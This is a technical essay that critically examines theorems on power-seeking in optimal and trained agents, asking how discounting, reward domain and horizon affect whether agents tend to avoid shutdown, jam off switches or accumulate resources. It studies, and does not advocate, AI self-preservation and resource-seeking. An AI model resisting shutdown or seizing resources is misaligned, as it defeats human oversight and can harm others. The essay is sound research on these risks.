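Corollary 45 compares individual next states, not categories of them. Suppose the agent has four possible next states and is still active in three of them. At γ = 0, each is optimal with probability 1/4, so 3/4 of IID reward functions favour some move that keeps the agent active. If the agent is active in a hundred next states and shut down in one, the share is 100/101. How the modeller describes the states matters here, as it does for patient agents. If no plausible objective depends on the differences between the three active states in the first example, merging them lowers the share from 3/4 to 1/2.

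The effect of a low discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. Setting γ to 0 makes an agent ignore everything after the next step, but a step in the model can represent a millisecond or a month. If the agent can disable its off switch and collect the benefit within one step, discounting between steps doesn't discourage it.

The corollary also assumes that rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. When the rewards at the next step are tied, later rewards break the tie, however small γ is. The machine with 50 corridor states and nine rooms has 61 states, so the orbit of a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has 61 members. OFF is optimal for the one that rewards the OFF state, and ON is optimal for the 59 that reward a corridor state or a room. The last member rewards the starting state, which doesn't affect the choice.

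This count is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, a reward in one of the rooms adds only about 10⁻⁵¹ to the return, but OFF adds nothing, so an optimal agent still walks down the corridor. Under uniform IID rewards, the same machine at the same discount factor gives an almost exactly even split between OFF and the corridor. Heavy discounting therefore protects against distant incentives only when a nearer reward competes with them, which never happens when an objective rewards only one outcome.

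When transitions are random, a myopic agent compares the average rewards of the possible next states. Suppose two actions each lead with certainty to a different state, and a third leads to one of two other states with equal probability. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each certain action is optimal with probability 17/48, about 35 per cent, and the random one with probability 7/24, about 29 per cent. The actions are no longer equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0, because an average of two draws is less likely to be extremely high than a single draw.

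The effect is stronger if the gamble is over states that the agent could also choose directly. Suppose a person will toss a coin to decide whether to switch the agent off before the next step. The agent can switch itself off, jam the switch, or let the coin decide. If the next state records only whether the agent is on or off, the value of letting the coin decide is exactly halfway between the values of the other two options, so it is never strictly the best choice. Half of IID reward functions favour jamming the switch, half favour switching off, and none favours letting the coin decide, even in the limit at γ = 0. The agent therefore tends to take the decision away from the person, though it does not tend to survive, and discounting has no effect on this tendency.

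Finally, a small γ restricts behaviour only in combination with a particular reward function. The appendix to the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues shows how to change the discount factor without changing the optimal policies. Given a reward function R, an old discount factor γ and a new one γ*, both strictly between 0 and 1, the new reward for state s is

V(s, γ) − γ* × (the highest average of V(s′, γ) that any action in s can achieve)

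where V is the optimal value under R and s′ is the next state. The new reward pays the agent in advance for the prospects of the state it has entered.

With the original Pac-Man rewards, the optimal policy goes right at γ = 0.9 and left at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 40.5 for the fork, 40 for the ghost, 45 for the corridor, 50 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. For a new discount factor of 0.1, the formula gives these rewards:

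| State | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0 | 40.5 − 0.1 × 45 = 36 |
| Ghost | 4 | 40 − 0.1 × 40 = 36 |
| Corridor | 0 | 45 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 |
| Cherry | 5 | 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 45 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 |

With the new rewards, Pac-Man goes right at γ = 0.1, since the corridor now gives a reward of 40 at the next step and the ghost gives only 36. The agent still discounts future rewards heavily, but it behaves exactly like the patient agent.

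This doesn't contradict Corollary 45, because under IID rewards the corridor's reward is related to what lies behind it only by chance. But a designer who rewards progress towards a distant goal creates that relation deliberately. An agent with a small γ can then still have a reason to keep its options open.

### Myopia as a change of reward domain

With γ near 0, reward on states can work like reward on actions. If each available action leads to a different next state, a reward for entering that state acts as a reward for taking that action. At the OFF-button machine, the agent's first press depends only on whether the state after ON or the state after OFF has the higher reward, just as if the rewards were attached to the buttons.

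This explains why extreme myopia gives the same even split as utility over action-observation histories, though for a different reason. With action histories, eight runs follow each button, and all of them count. The number of runs doesn't matter under extreme myopia, because nothing after the next state affects the choice. As soon as γ rises, state rewards favour ON again, while ON and OFF remain equal in the action-history case because that calculation has no discount factor.

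The equivalence also fails when two actions lead to the same state, as they do after OFF. There, only a reward on state-action pairs can favour one button over the other. Such a reward also removes the need for a limit at γ = 0, because the agent's present action affects its immediate reward. The myopic agent presses the button with the highest immediate reward, and under continuous IID rewards all the buttons are equally likely to have it.

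Discounting has no direct counterpart for free utility over observation histories, because this utility contains no separate rewards for γ to shrink. There is therefore no reason to expect a small γ to reduce the figure of 8/9 for the OFF-button machine.

A modeller can introduce discounting by giving the agent a reward at each step that depends on all the screens so far, which is equivalent to a state-based reward where the state records those screens. If the agent stays in its final state forever, the share of continuous IID reward functions that favour ON goes from 1/2 as γ approaches 0 to 8/9 as γ approaches 1. The modeller must therefore specify whether the objective assigns a reward at each step or a single value to the whole record, even when the record of screens is the same.

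### Discounting and limited planning depth

A small discount factor makes an agent care less about later rewards, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the agent can plan. The agents in the theorems have no such limit. Even at γ = 0.1, they compare every policy exactly over the infinite future, however small the difference. People often use "short-sighted" for both a small discount factor and a limited planning depth, but the two lead to different behavior in the corridor.

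Suppose an agent adds up the undiscounted rewards from the next d steps and ignores all later ones. There are again 50 corridor states and nine rooms, and rewards are uniform. If d is 50 or less, the agent sees only the corridor on one side and the OFF state on the other, so it chooses ON with probability exactly 1/2. If d is larger, the corridor's share of the weight is 50/d, and the argument used for the discounted case gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × (d − 50)/d for choosing ON. This probability is about 0.508 at a depth of 51 and 0.70 at a depth of 100.

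A discount factor of 0.98 also gives a horizon of roughly 50 steps, but rewards beyond it still count. ON is therefore optimal with probability 0.646, compared with 0.5 for the planner that looks 50 steps ahead.

The contrast is greater when all the reward lies in one room. A planner that looks ten steps ahead finds zero reward after both buttons, so it has no reason to press either. A discounting agent with γ = 0.1 presses ON, as in the count of 61 variants, because the room's discounted reward is still above zero. If a safety argument needs the agent to be indifferent to distant outcomes, a strict limit on how far ahead its objective extends is enough, but a small positive γ isn't.

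A planner with limited search depth can still favour keeping its options open more strongly than that depth would suggest. Practical planners usually account for what lies beyond their search by estimating the value of the positions where it stops. A traditional chess program, for example, looks some moves ahead and then scores the position partly by counting pieces. An extra rook tends to help even if the search doesn't reach the moves where it is used. An agent whose search stops before the end of the corridor might similarly prefer positions with more open routes, and so press ON for reward functions under which a complete calculation would favour OFF.

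If the value estimate is accurate, search depth hardly matters. An agent that looks one step ahead and scores each next state by its true optimal value at γ = 0.99 makes the same choices as an agent that plans the whole future at γ = 0.99. Under uniform rewards, this one-step agent presses ON with probability 0.742 when the corridor has 50 states. Predicting how far into the future such an agent's choices account for rewards therefore requires both the discount factor behind its value estimates and the number of steps it searches.

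## Why are the strongest shutdown results proved without discounting?

The strongest shutdown results leave out discounting because average reward depends only on where the agent ends up. To compare survival with shutdown, we then need to match only their final states, which we can do by swapping two final rewards. With any discounting, rewards along the way also count, and the majority that holds in every orbit under average reward can fail, even when γ is extremely close to 1.

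### Where a policy spends its time

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, as they called the 2020 version of their paper, proved their main theorem only in the limit as γ approaches 1. The 2021 version generalises it with *recurrent state distributions* (RSDs). An RSD lists the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. To find it, multiply the policy's visit distribution by 1 − γ, so that the weights add up to 1, and let γ approach 1. For the Pac-Man policy that goes right and then to the cherry, the shares are:

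| γ | Fork | Corridor | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 1 (limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's long-run share of time multiplied by its reward. The corridor's share is 0, so even a reward of minus a million there does not change the average.

If every policy ends in a state it never leaves, average reward works like a utility function over final states, which is how Turner and Tadepalli describe their Pac-Man agent. Removing the discount therefore also narrows the effective reward domain to those states.

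In the eight-state environment used to illustrate Proposition 6.9, the agent can stay forever in the dead end (shutdown), in room B on the left, or in room C or D on the right. It can also alternate between A and B, or between C and D. Alternating between C and D earns the average of their rewards, so it is never better than staying in the better room. But the agent can keep collecting A's reward only by alternating between A and B, so that can be the single best choice. Under any policy, the fraction of time the agent spends in the two entrances goes to zero in the long run.

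### Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from the same state. If one set contains a copy of the other, ending up in the larger set tends to be optimal under average reward, in the orbit sense. The theorem also requires that no RSD outside the two sets share a state with one inside them, unless the outside RSD is never the single best choice.

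The eight-state environment shows why this condition is there. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each long-run option is optimal with the following probability (the calculation is not from the paper):

| Long-run option | Probability of being optimal |
|---|---|
| Dead end | 113/480, or about 0.235 |
| B forever | 1/5, or 0.200 |
| A and B in turn | 3/32, or about 0.094 |
| C forever | about 0.235 |
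| D forever | about 0.235 |

Staying in the dead end forever is more likely to be optimal than staying in room B forever, even though swapping the dead end with room B turns one option into the other. This is because alternating between A and B also uses room B, and it beats staying in B whenever A has the higher reward. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to B alone. It does apply if the larger set includes both options on the left, which are together optimal with probability 0.294.

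Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown directly. The smaller set contains one state in which the agent can stay forever, and the larger set contains every other long-run option. Together the two sets cover every long-run option, so the further condition holds automatically. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if the agent can reach another state where it can stay forever. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any given state of this kind.

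In Pac-Man, the given state is the "game over" that follows immediate death. The corollary covers this case, although Proposition 6.9 doesn't, and it applies equally to a maze with one corridor or thousands of junctions. But the corollary concerns a single given state, so if the modeller splits shutdown into many final states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, it applies to each of them separately and not to the whole group.

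The 2020 version also claims that agents tend to keep a game of tic-tac-toe going as long as possible. This is too strong if it describes the whole game. A game can end on 958 different boards, and only 78 of them are full. If one agent placed both players' marks and rewards on the final boards were IID, it would fill the board only about 8 per cent of the time. The theorem supports the narrower claim that the agent tends not to end the game on a given move if playing on can lead to more final boards.

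### How large the majority is

The 2020 version analyzes a small navigation problem from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The agent can stay in any state it reaches, and one state stands for shutdown. Turner and colleagues calculate that if rewards are continuous and IID, 10/11 of reward functions have farsighted optimal policies that avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of eleven possible final states.

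They add that the same share of agents would take preventive action to avoid a forced shutdown, "no matter how complex the preventative action". The missing discount matters most here. Suppose prevention takes the agent through 100 unavoidable states before it can choose among the ten alternatives, while shutdown is one step away. The share of reward functions that favour prevention then falls from 10/11 without discounting to about 65 per cent at γ = 0.99, by the corridor formula for uniform rewards.

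In an appendix on optimal policies, Turner and Tadepalli strengthen Theorem 6.13 from one copy to n copies. In the eight-state environment, the dead end can trade places with B, C or D, so n is 3 and avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, counting ties. This bound is close to the actual figure under uniform IID rewards, where avoiding shutdown is optimal about 76.5 per cent of the time. The strengthened theorem also gives 10/11 for the textbook problem, now in every orbit and not just across random draws.

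Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes immediate death average-optimal in Pac-Man. The bound would give this figure if survival led to 999,999 final states, each with its own reward.

### One penalty is enough to lose the majority

The next check, which is also not from the papers, shows how much depends on leaving out the discount. In the eight-state environment, assign a reward of −1 to one state and 0 to the other seven. The orbit has eight members, one for each position of the penalty. Compare going left with shutting down:

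| State with reward −1 | Better choice, 0 < γ < 1 | Better choice, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | left | left |
| Left entrance | shutdown | tie |
| Room B | shutdown | shutdown |
| Any of the other five | tie | tie |

If the penalty is on room B, an agent that goes left can't avoid it, because it can't stay in A. If the penalty is on the entrance, the agent incurs it once on the way in, which lowers its discounted return by γ but doesn't affect its average reward. So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is better for two members and left is better for one. Under average reward, each option is better for one member, which is consistent with Theorem 6.13.

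Thorstad presents the option-preservation theorem as ranking right above left and left above shutdown "for any discount rate". The first ranking is correct, as the matching lists in the proof of Proposition 6.9 show, but the second is not. Thorstad justifies it by claiming that the visit distributions available in the dead end are, after relabelling, a subset of those available from the left entrance. But an agent in the dead end spends every step in one state, while an agent at the left entrance has to leave it immediately, so no relabelling turns the dead end's visit distribution into one available from the left entrance.

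Going right doesn't rank above shutdown at every discount factor either. Assign −1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the rest, which can be done in 28 ways. For γ strictly between 0 and 1:

- Shutdown is optimal and going right isn't in 7 cases. In 6 of them one penalty is on the right entrance and the other is not on the dead end. In the seventh, C and D have the penalties.
- Going right is optimal and shutdown isn't in 6 cases. One penalty is on the dead end and the other is anywhere except the right entrance.

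The remaining 15 cases don't separate the two. Under average reward, by contrast, 7 cases favour right and only 1 favours shutdown.

Thorstad's statement about POWER is correct, although his argument for it has the same gap. At every discount factor, going left tends to give more POWER than shutting down, because POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent has just entered. Without that reward, "B forever" matches "dead end forever" at every step.

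The ranking also survives for some random draws. If rewards are uniform and IID, left beats shutdown in a direct comparison with probability

1/2 + γ/(6(1 + γ))

which is about 0.556 at γ = 0.5, 0.579 at γ = 0.9 and 0.583 in the limit at γ = 1. What fails below γ = 1 is the guarantee for every orbit, which is the sense of "most" that Thorstad uses.

One of Thorstad's illustrations also depends on the agent being patient. He starts with an agent that prefers shutdown and permutes its rewards, so that shutdown gives 1, a room on the right gives 3, each room on the left gives 2, and the entrances give 0. He says the resulting agent prefers to go right. If values are scaled so that shutdown is worth 1, going right is worth 3γ, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 1/3.

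Thorstad omits Corollary 6.14 from his presentation, saying in a footnote that it would make the mathematics considerably more demanding. But the claim about shutdown depends on this corollary. If anything, the error makes his opponents' theorem look stronger than the one they proved. It doesn't damage his case against the theorems, since he objects that resisting shutdown is far from disempowering humanity and that permuted goals reveal little about an agent's behaviour.

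### What carries over when γ is close to 1

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, for a single reward function in a finite MDP, the set of optimal policies stops changing once the discount factor γ passes some threshold below 1. Policies that are optimal for every γ above that threshold are called *Blackwell optimal*. Turner and colleagues add that, in a deterministic environment, the ranking of any two routes from the same state can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ varies, where |S| is the number of states.

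The threshold depends on the reward function. In an example from the 2020 version, one final state has reward 1 and another has 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. If the agent can enter the second immediately but needs an extra, unrewarded step to reach the first, waiting is better only when γ exceeds 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01 the threshold is 0.99, and for ε = 0.000001 it is 0.999999. Therefore, no discount factor below 1 exceeds the threshold for every reward function.

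An orbit, however, has finitely many members, at most 8! = 40,320 in the eight-state environment. If none of them has a tie in average reward, the orbit divides exactly as it does under average reward once the discount factor exceeds the largest of their thresholds. In the Pac-Man orbit with the rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0, a majority favoured the ghost at γ = 1/2. The last members to switch, at γ = 14/15 (about 0.933), have 14 on the ghost, 0 on the corridor and 15 on a fruit. At any higher discount factor, 80 members favour the fruit and 40 the ghost.

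Ties are the exception, which is why the penalty example fails however close γ is to 1. When the penalty is on the left entrance, going left and shutting down have the same average reward, so the discounted agent chooses between them based on the reward it receives along the way.

Turner and colleagues use two definitions of optimality at γ = 1, which give different results in the penalty example. Theorem 6.13 uses average reward, which gives the tied vote. Their general definition takes the limit of the discounted optimal policies as γ approaches 1, so the penalty at the entrance still counts and shutdown keeps its two-to-one lead. With continuous IID rewards, different final states tie with probability zero, so the agent ends up in the same state under both definitions.

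Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ, including at γ = 0 and γ = 1. So if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some distribution of rewards, it also has more at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment and the distribution.

The tendency can also hold at every γ below 1 but disappear under average reward. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of two working states, where it stays until it breaks down. At each step it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down, which puts it in the shutdown state permanently. A discounting agent prefers to work whenever either working state has a higher reward than shutdown, which happens with probability 2/3 under continuous IID rewards. Under average reward, rewards received before the breakdown don't affect the average, so all policies are equally good.

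Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply to this machine because shutdown is the only place where it can stay forever. The objection is realistic, since every real machine eventually wears out. In 2020, Turner and colleagues conceded a related limitation, that a rich environment may contain only one cycle and that their results are "ill-suited for such a situation". A defender can use the limit of discounted policies instead, which keeps the 2/3 in this example, but then a penalty on the way can overturn an orbit majority.

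### Resources and moves that the agent can undo

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation. It goes beyond Corollary 6.14 by moving from average reward to high discount factors, from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources, and from one agent to several. The 2020 version leaves formal settings with several agents to future work.

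Thorstad points out that the conjecture comes without extended argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove some of those options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Thorstad adds that an agent could value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Raising γ doesn't address either point, because both concern things the model leaves out.

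One part of the conjecture has some formal support. In the 2020 version, Turner and colleagues prove for deterministic environments with IID rewards that if an agent can get from one state to another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second in the limit as γ approaches 1. If a rich agent can give its money away and reach the poor agent's position, it therefore has at least as much POWER as the poor agent in this limit. But if the poor agent can also earn the money, each can reach the other's position, and their POWER is equal in the limit.

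This is the limiting case of the earlier bound on reversible moves, (1 − γ) times the range of rewards, which has a short proof. From state s, the agent can move to s′ and then continue in the best way, so

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) × (average reward of s′) + γ × POWER(s′, γ)

Subtracting both sides from POWER(s′, γ) shows that the POWER of s′ exceeds that of the other state by at most (1 − γ) times the gap between POWER(s′, γ) and the average reward at s′. This gap can't exceed the range of rewards. The same argument works in the other direction.

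Repeating the argument shows that if the poor agent needs k steps to earn the money back, the rich agent's lead is at most (1 − γᵏ) times the range of rewards. For ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. A more farsighted agent therefore has a stronger reason to seize resources only if losing them is permanent or very slow to reverse, for example because somebody else would take them for good.

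### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that leads to a state with more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with γ = 1 and uniform IID rewards, in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. North is optimal with probability 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

Three rooms in a row give the same POWER values. North leads to the first room and north-east to the second. The agent can stay in any room or move on to the next, but it can't go back. It can end up in any of the three rooms from the first, and in either of the last two from the second, so POWER is 3/4 in the first room and 2/3 in the second.

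In a third of draws, the first room has the highest reward and the agent should go north. Otherwise the second or third room is best, and the agent should go north-east, because going north first would add a step in a room with a lower reward. The extra option raises POWER because POWER averages over all reward functions, but an agent with a particular reward function already knows whether it wants that option.

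These probabilities use the limit of discounted policies as γ approaches 1. Under average reward, a wasted step does not lower the return, so going north is optimal for every reward function despite the detour, while going north-east is optimal for only two-thirds of them. An agent with γ just below 1 usually does better without the detour.

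## Do the same conditions govern agents that are not optimal?

Largely the same conditions govern agents that are not optimal. The counting argument works for any decision procedure where permuting the parameters moves the choice to other outcomes, and many suboptimal procedures behave this way. The reward domain still matters because it determines which outcomes the parameters can distinguish, and the horizon matters because it determines which outcomes affect the choice. For trained neural networks, however, the published proofs cover only small or heavily simplified cases.

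### Retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure by the probability that it selects an outcome from a given set under a parameter setting θ. The setting may be a utility function or anything else whose entries can be permuted. A setting *favours* set B over set A if it makes the procedure more likely to select from B than from A. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

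This is enough for a majority in every orbit, by the last step of the pairing argument, because φ matches each orbit member that favours A with its own partner in the same orbit, and that partner favours B.

For optimal policies, retargetability followed from a match between two lists of routes. Here it is an assumption, which makes the theorem much broader, but applying the theorem to a particular procedure requires first checking that the procedure is retargetable. *Multiple* retargetability requires N permutations whose results never coincide, and it gives the N-to-one majority of the scaling law.

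Turner and Tadepalli give several examples of decision rules for Pac-Man at the fork. The maximiser goes to the terminal state with the highest utility. The random chooser picks each terminal state with probability 1/3, whatever its parameters are. The numerical rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. The stubborn rule always goes to the ghost.

They also consider *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(utility/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. A *satisficer* chooses at random among all outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. The table counts how each rule treats its six settings, which are the numbers 1 to 6 for the numerical rule and the six arrangements of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 for the others. (The row for T = 20 is an addition.)

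| Rule | Settings favouring the fruit | Settings favouring the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random chooser | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Numerical rule | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stubborn rule | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the stubborn rule fails the test, since no permutation makes it choose the fruit. The random chooser passes even though its parameters have no effect, because no setting makes it favour the ghost and so the permutation has nothing to change. A rule that always chose the fruit would pass for the same reason, so the name "retargetable" is slightly misleading.

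Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour the fruit for the maximiser, the minimiser, the Boltzmann agent and the satisficer. They include the satisficer by mistake. With a threshold of 3, the utilities 10 and 5 both meet it, so the fruit has a strict advantage only when the ghost has utility 0. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours the ghost.

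In this example, more noise does not weaken the tendency to favour the larger set of outcomes. At T = 20, the agent chooses even a ghost worth 10 only 42 per cent of the time, because the two fruits have more combined weight. An agent that chooses badly among outcomes can therefore choose from the larger set more often than one that chooses well.

A general theorem explains why so many rules pass. If a rule uses only the expected utilities of the available options, B contains N copies of A, and the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged, then the rule favours B at least N times as often as A in every orbit. A rule with a built-in preference for particular options may not show this tendency. For example, a *quantilizer* draws at random from the best fraction of its options, as weighted by a base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for a uniform base and conjecture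 it for bases that give every option in B at least as much weight as any option in A. But if the base puts 98 per cent of its weight on the ghost, and the quantilizer draws from the whole distribution, it goes to the ghost 98 per cent of the time under every utility function.

### Which outcomes the parameters can distinguish

Power-seeking results still depend on the reward domain when agents are not optimal. Suppose the OFF-button machine's agent has a separate utility for each of the 16 action-observation histories and chooses by a rule that uses only these utilities. The earlier swap of ON and OFF at the start of every run then reverses the agent's preference, whichever button it favoured.

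The procedure is therefore retargetable from OFF to ON and from ON to OFF. By the theorem, each button then has at least as many settings in its favour as the other, so they have equally many. This is true of a maximiser, a minimiser, a satisficer and a Boltzmann agent at any temperature.

If utilities are IID, symmetry also gives the exact probability for each domain. A rule that selects exactly one outcome based only on utilities will select each of n outcomes with probability 1/n, averaged over utility draws. An agent using any such rule therefore presses ON with the same probability as an optimal agent: 2/3 for final screens, 8/9 for observation histories and 1/2 for action-observation histories.

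The argument applies to agents that choose among *outcomes*. An agent that presses buttons at random presses ON half the time, while one that picks an observation history at random and then carries it out presses ON with probability 8/9. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. Suppose staying active required ten correct presses in a row, each a choice between two buttons. An agent pressing at random would succeed with probability 1/1,024, but an agent that had chosen an outcome requiring those presses would make all ten correctly.

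Turner and Tadepalli worry less about retargetability over actions than over final outcomes, but they also consider it less useful. A designer who can change only which buttons an agent presses, and not what it achieves, would have to work out the plan for the agent.

### Where the horizon enters

The retargetability theorem contains no discount factor, but the agent's horizon affects whether its decision procedure meets the theorem's conditions. If an agent at the OFF-button machine looks only one step ahead, swapping the rewards of the two next states reverses its preference, whichever button it preferred. Neither button therefore has a majority, as under extreme myopia. The eight histories that follow ON make no difference, because the agent does not respond to them under any parameter setting.

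Discounting can also make a procedure fail to be retargetable. In the earlier Pac-Man orbit with rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0, 70 variants favoured the ghost and 50 the fruit at γ = 1/2. No orbit could have a majority favouring the ghost if the maximiser of discounted return were retargetable from the ghost to the fruit. That maximiser is therefore not retargetable at this discount factor, although the maximiser of average reward is.

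Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a sequence of procedures approaches one that tends to seek power, every procedure far enough along the sequence does too. Their example is *value iteration*, an algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's value until the resulting policy is optimal. They suggest that an agent using it would tend to seek power after some long but finite running time.

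How long a procedure must run depends on where the options are. If all estimates start at zero, value iteration after t rounds accounts for only the next t steps of reward, like the earlier planner with limited depth. With 50 corridor states and uniform rewards, it therefore needs more than 50 rounds to show any tendency. The mild conditions would also have to deal with ties. A sequence of procedures might favour OFF by a margin that shrinks to zero. The limit would then be a tie, which satisfies the orbit inequality, even though every procedure in the sequence violates it.

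### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game gives points so rarely that learning algorithms long played it poorly. At the start, the player can move left, right, up or down, or jump.

They first consider an agent that chooses its opening move by the immediate reward for each action. Moving down is one of five actions, so swapping its reward with each of the other four shows that reward functions against moving down outnumber those for it by at least four to one. They then suppose that the player dies unless it moves down. The greedy agent still avoids moving down for most reward functions, so it dies. If the agent's reward depends instead on where it ends up, most reward functions favour moving down, because the agent can reach later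 outcomes only that way. Whether the counting argument predicts death or survival therefore depends on the reward domain and the horizon.

Turner and Tadepalli next ask whether an agent tends to leave the first room. The reward depends on the screen at step 1,000, and any screen can have any reward. Of the screens the agent could bring about by then, some can be produced only by leaving the room. They prove that a maximiser's majority for leaving is at least the ratio of these screens to the rest, rounded down. They do not calculate this ratio, but they argue informally that it is very large because leaving gives access to more rooms, scores and inventories.

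The 1,000-step horizon matters here. If the reward depended on the screen after a single step, the player could not have left the room yet, so the maximiser would stay there under every reward function.

The reward domain matters as well. Turner and Tadepalli next let the reward depend only on the items in the player's inventory, with one weight for each of the four kinds of item. The player can get only a key in the first room, but elsewhere it can get a sword, a torch or an amulet. The proven majority for leaving falls to three to one. All the additional screens are still available, but most of them now differ only in ways that don't affect the reward.

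So far, these agents work out the best outcome exactly. Turner and Tadepalli also consider agents that learn by trial and error:

| Procedure | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that tries the five opening moves 100 times in total | Favours the other moves over down by at least four to one | Proof, with approximations |
| DQN, a deep learning algorithm from 2015 | Not retargetable away from the first room | Inference from published scores |
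| Learner that can explore three more rooms | Retargetable away from the first room | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that explores far better | More strongly retargetable | Judgment that it would probably explore well enough |

The first learner usually takes the action it rates highest but explores with a small probability ε. The proof uses a lower bound of 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰ on the probability that the learner finds the best action, and treats this as approximately 1. The bound is about 92 per cent at ε = 0.1 but only 22 per cent at ε = 0.01, so the approximation requires reasonably frequent exploration.

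DQN scored zero in the published tests, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. Without the key it could not leave the room to find the other items, so changing their rewards had no effect on what it learned. Even if the training objective doesn't discount a reward, a learner that never reaches it is unaffected by it, like a planner whose horizon is too short to include it.

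The informal argument about three more rooms assumes that every item has a different positive weight. Turner and Tadepalli reason that a learner that stays in the first room must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave to get the sword. But they also list holding both items as a possible result of exploring. Both items together are worth more than the key alone under any positive weights, so a learner that reliably found the best inventory would always leave. The argument needs the swap only for a learner that sometimes settles for one item.

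If all weights are zero, swapping them changes nothing, and a learner that stays put by default will keep doing so. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case from their analysis of learners. The ideal maximiser would usually leave in this case, because it breaks ties at random among screens. A trained policy can differ because it can have default behaviour that does not come from its reward function.

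Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these examples that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that systems trained with them will eventually tend to seek power in the real world. The first claim is plausible, since an algorithm can't be redirected to an outcome it can't learn. But the strength of the resulting tendency would still depend on which outcomes the training rewards distinguish, as the drop from a huge ratio to three to one shows. The proofs also don't cover deep networks, for which swapping two rewards might replace an easy task with one the network fails to learn.

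### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorem to the goals an agent might acquire in training. They suppose the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They assume training is equally likely to select any goal in this set.

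Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown leads to a state that pays its reward once. The alternatives lead to states that the agent can visit again and again. The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of such a repeatable state:

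1. Calculate the expected number of visits to the repeatable state, weighting each visit by the discount factor for its delay. Suppose the total is greater than 1.
2. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of the repeatable state. Otherwise the agent could get more by visiting the latter.
3. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward more than once in discounted terms, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
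4. The agent saw neither state in training, so the new reward function still belongs to the training-compatible set.

If n states pass the test in the first step, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. More states pass as γ rises. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the weighted number of visits to that state is γᵏ/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5 for k = 1, about 0.835 for k = 10 and about 0.944 for k = 50.

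The result is much stronger than the earlier ones at the same discount factor. With nine rooms behind 50 corridor states and γ = 0.95, the guarantee is 9/10. In the earlier version of that machine, where the OFF state gave its reward at every step, ON was optimal for only about 53 per cent of uniform reward functions.

The reason is the rule for rewarding shutdown. A case that Krakovna and Kramar do not discuss, in which the agent has no options to preserve, shows this. The agent chooses between shutting down and staying forever in a single active state, with both rewards uniform between 0 and 1. If shutdown is rewarded only once, staying active is optimal with probability (1 + γ)/2, which is 95 per cent at γ = 0.9. If shutdown is rewarded at every step, the probability is 1/2 at any discount factor. Much of the tendency in this model therefore comes from being rewarded for longer rather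 than from having more outcomes to choose from.

This result also depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If the two rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 0, shutdown ends a stream of penalties, and staying active is optimal in only 5 per cent of draws at γ = 0.9. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore reverse the result. In the models of Turner and colleagues, where terminal states give reward forever, adding a constant does not change any decision.

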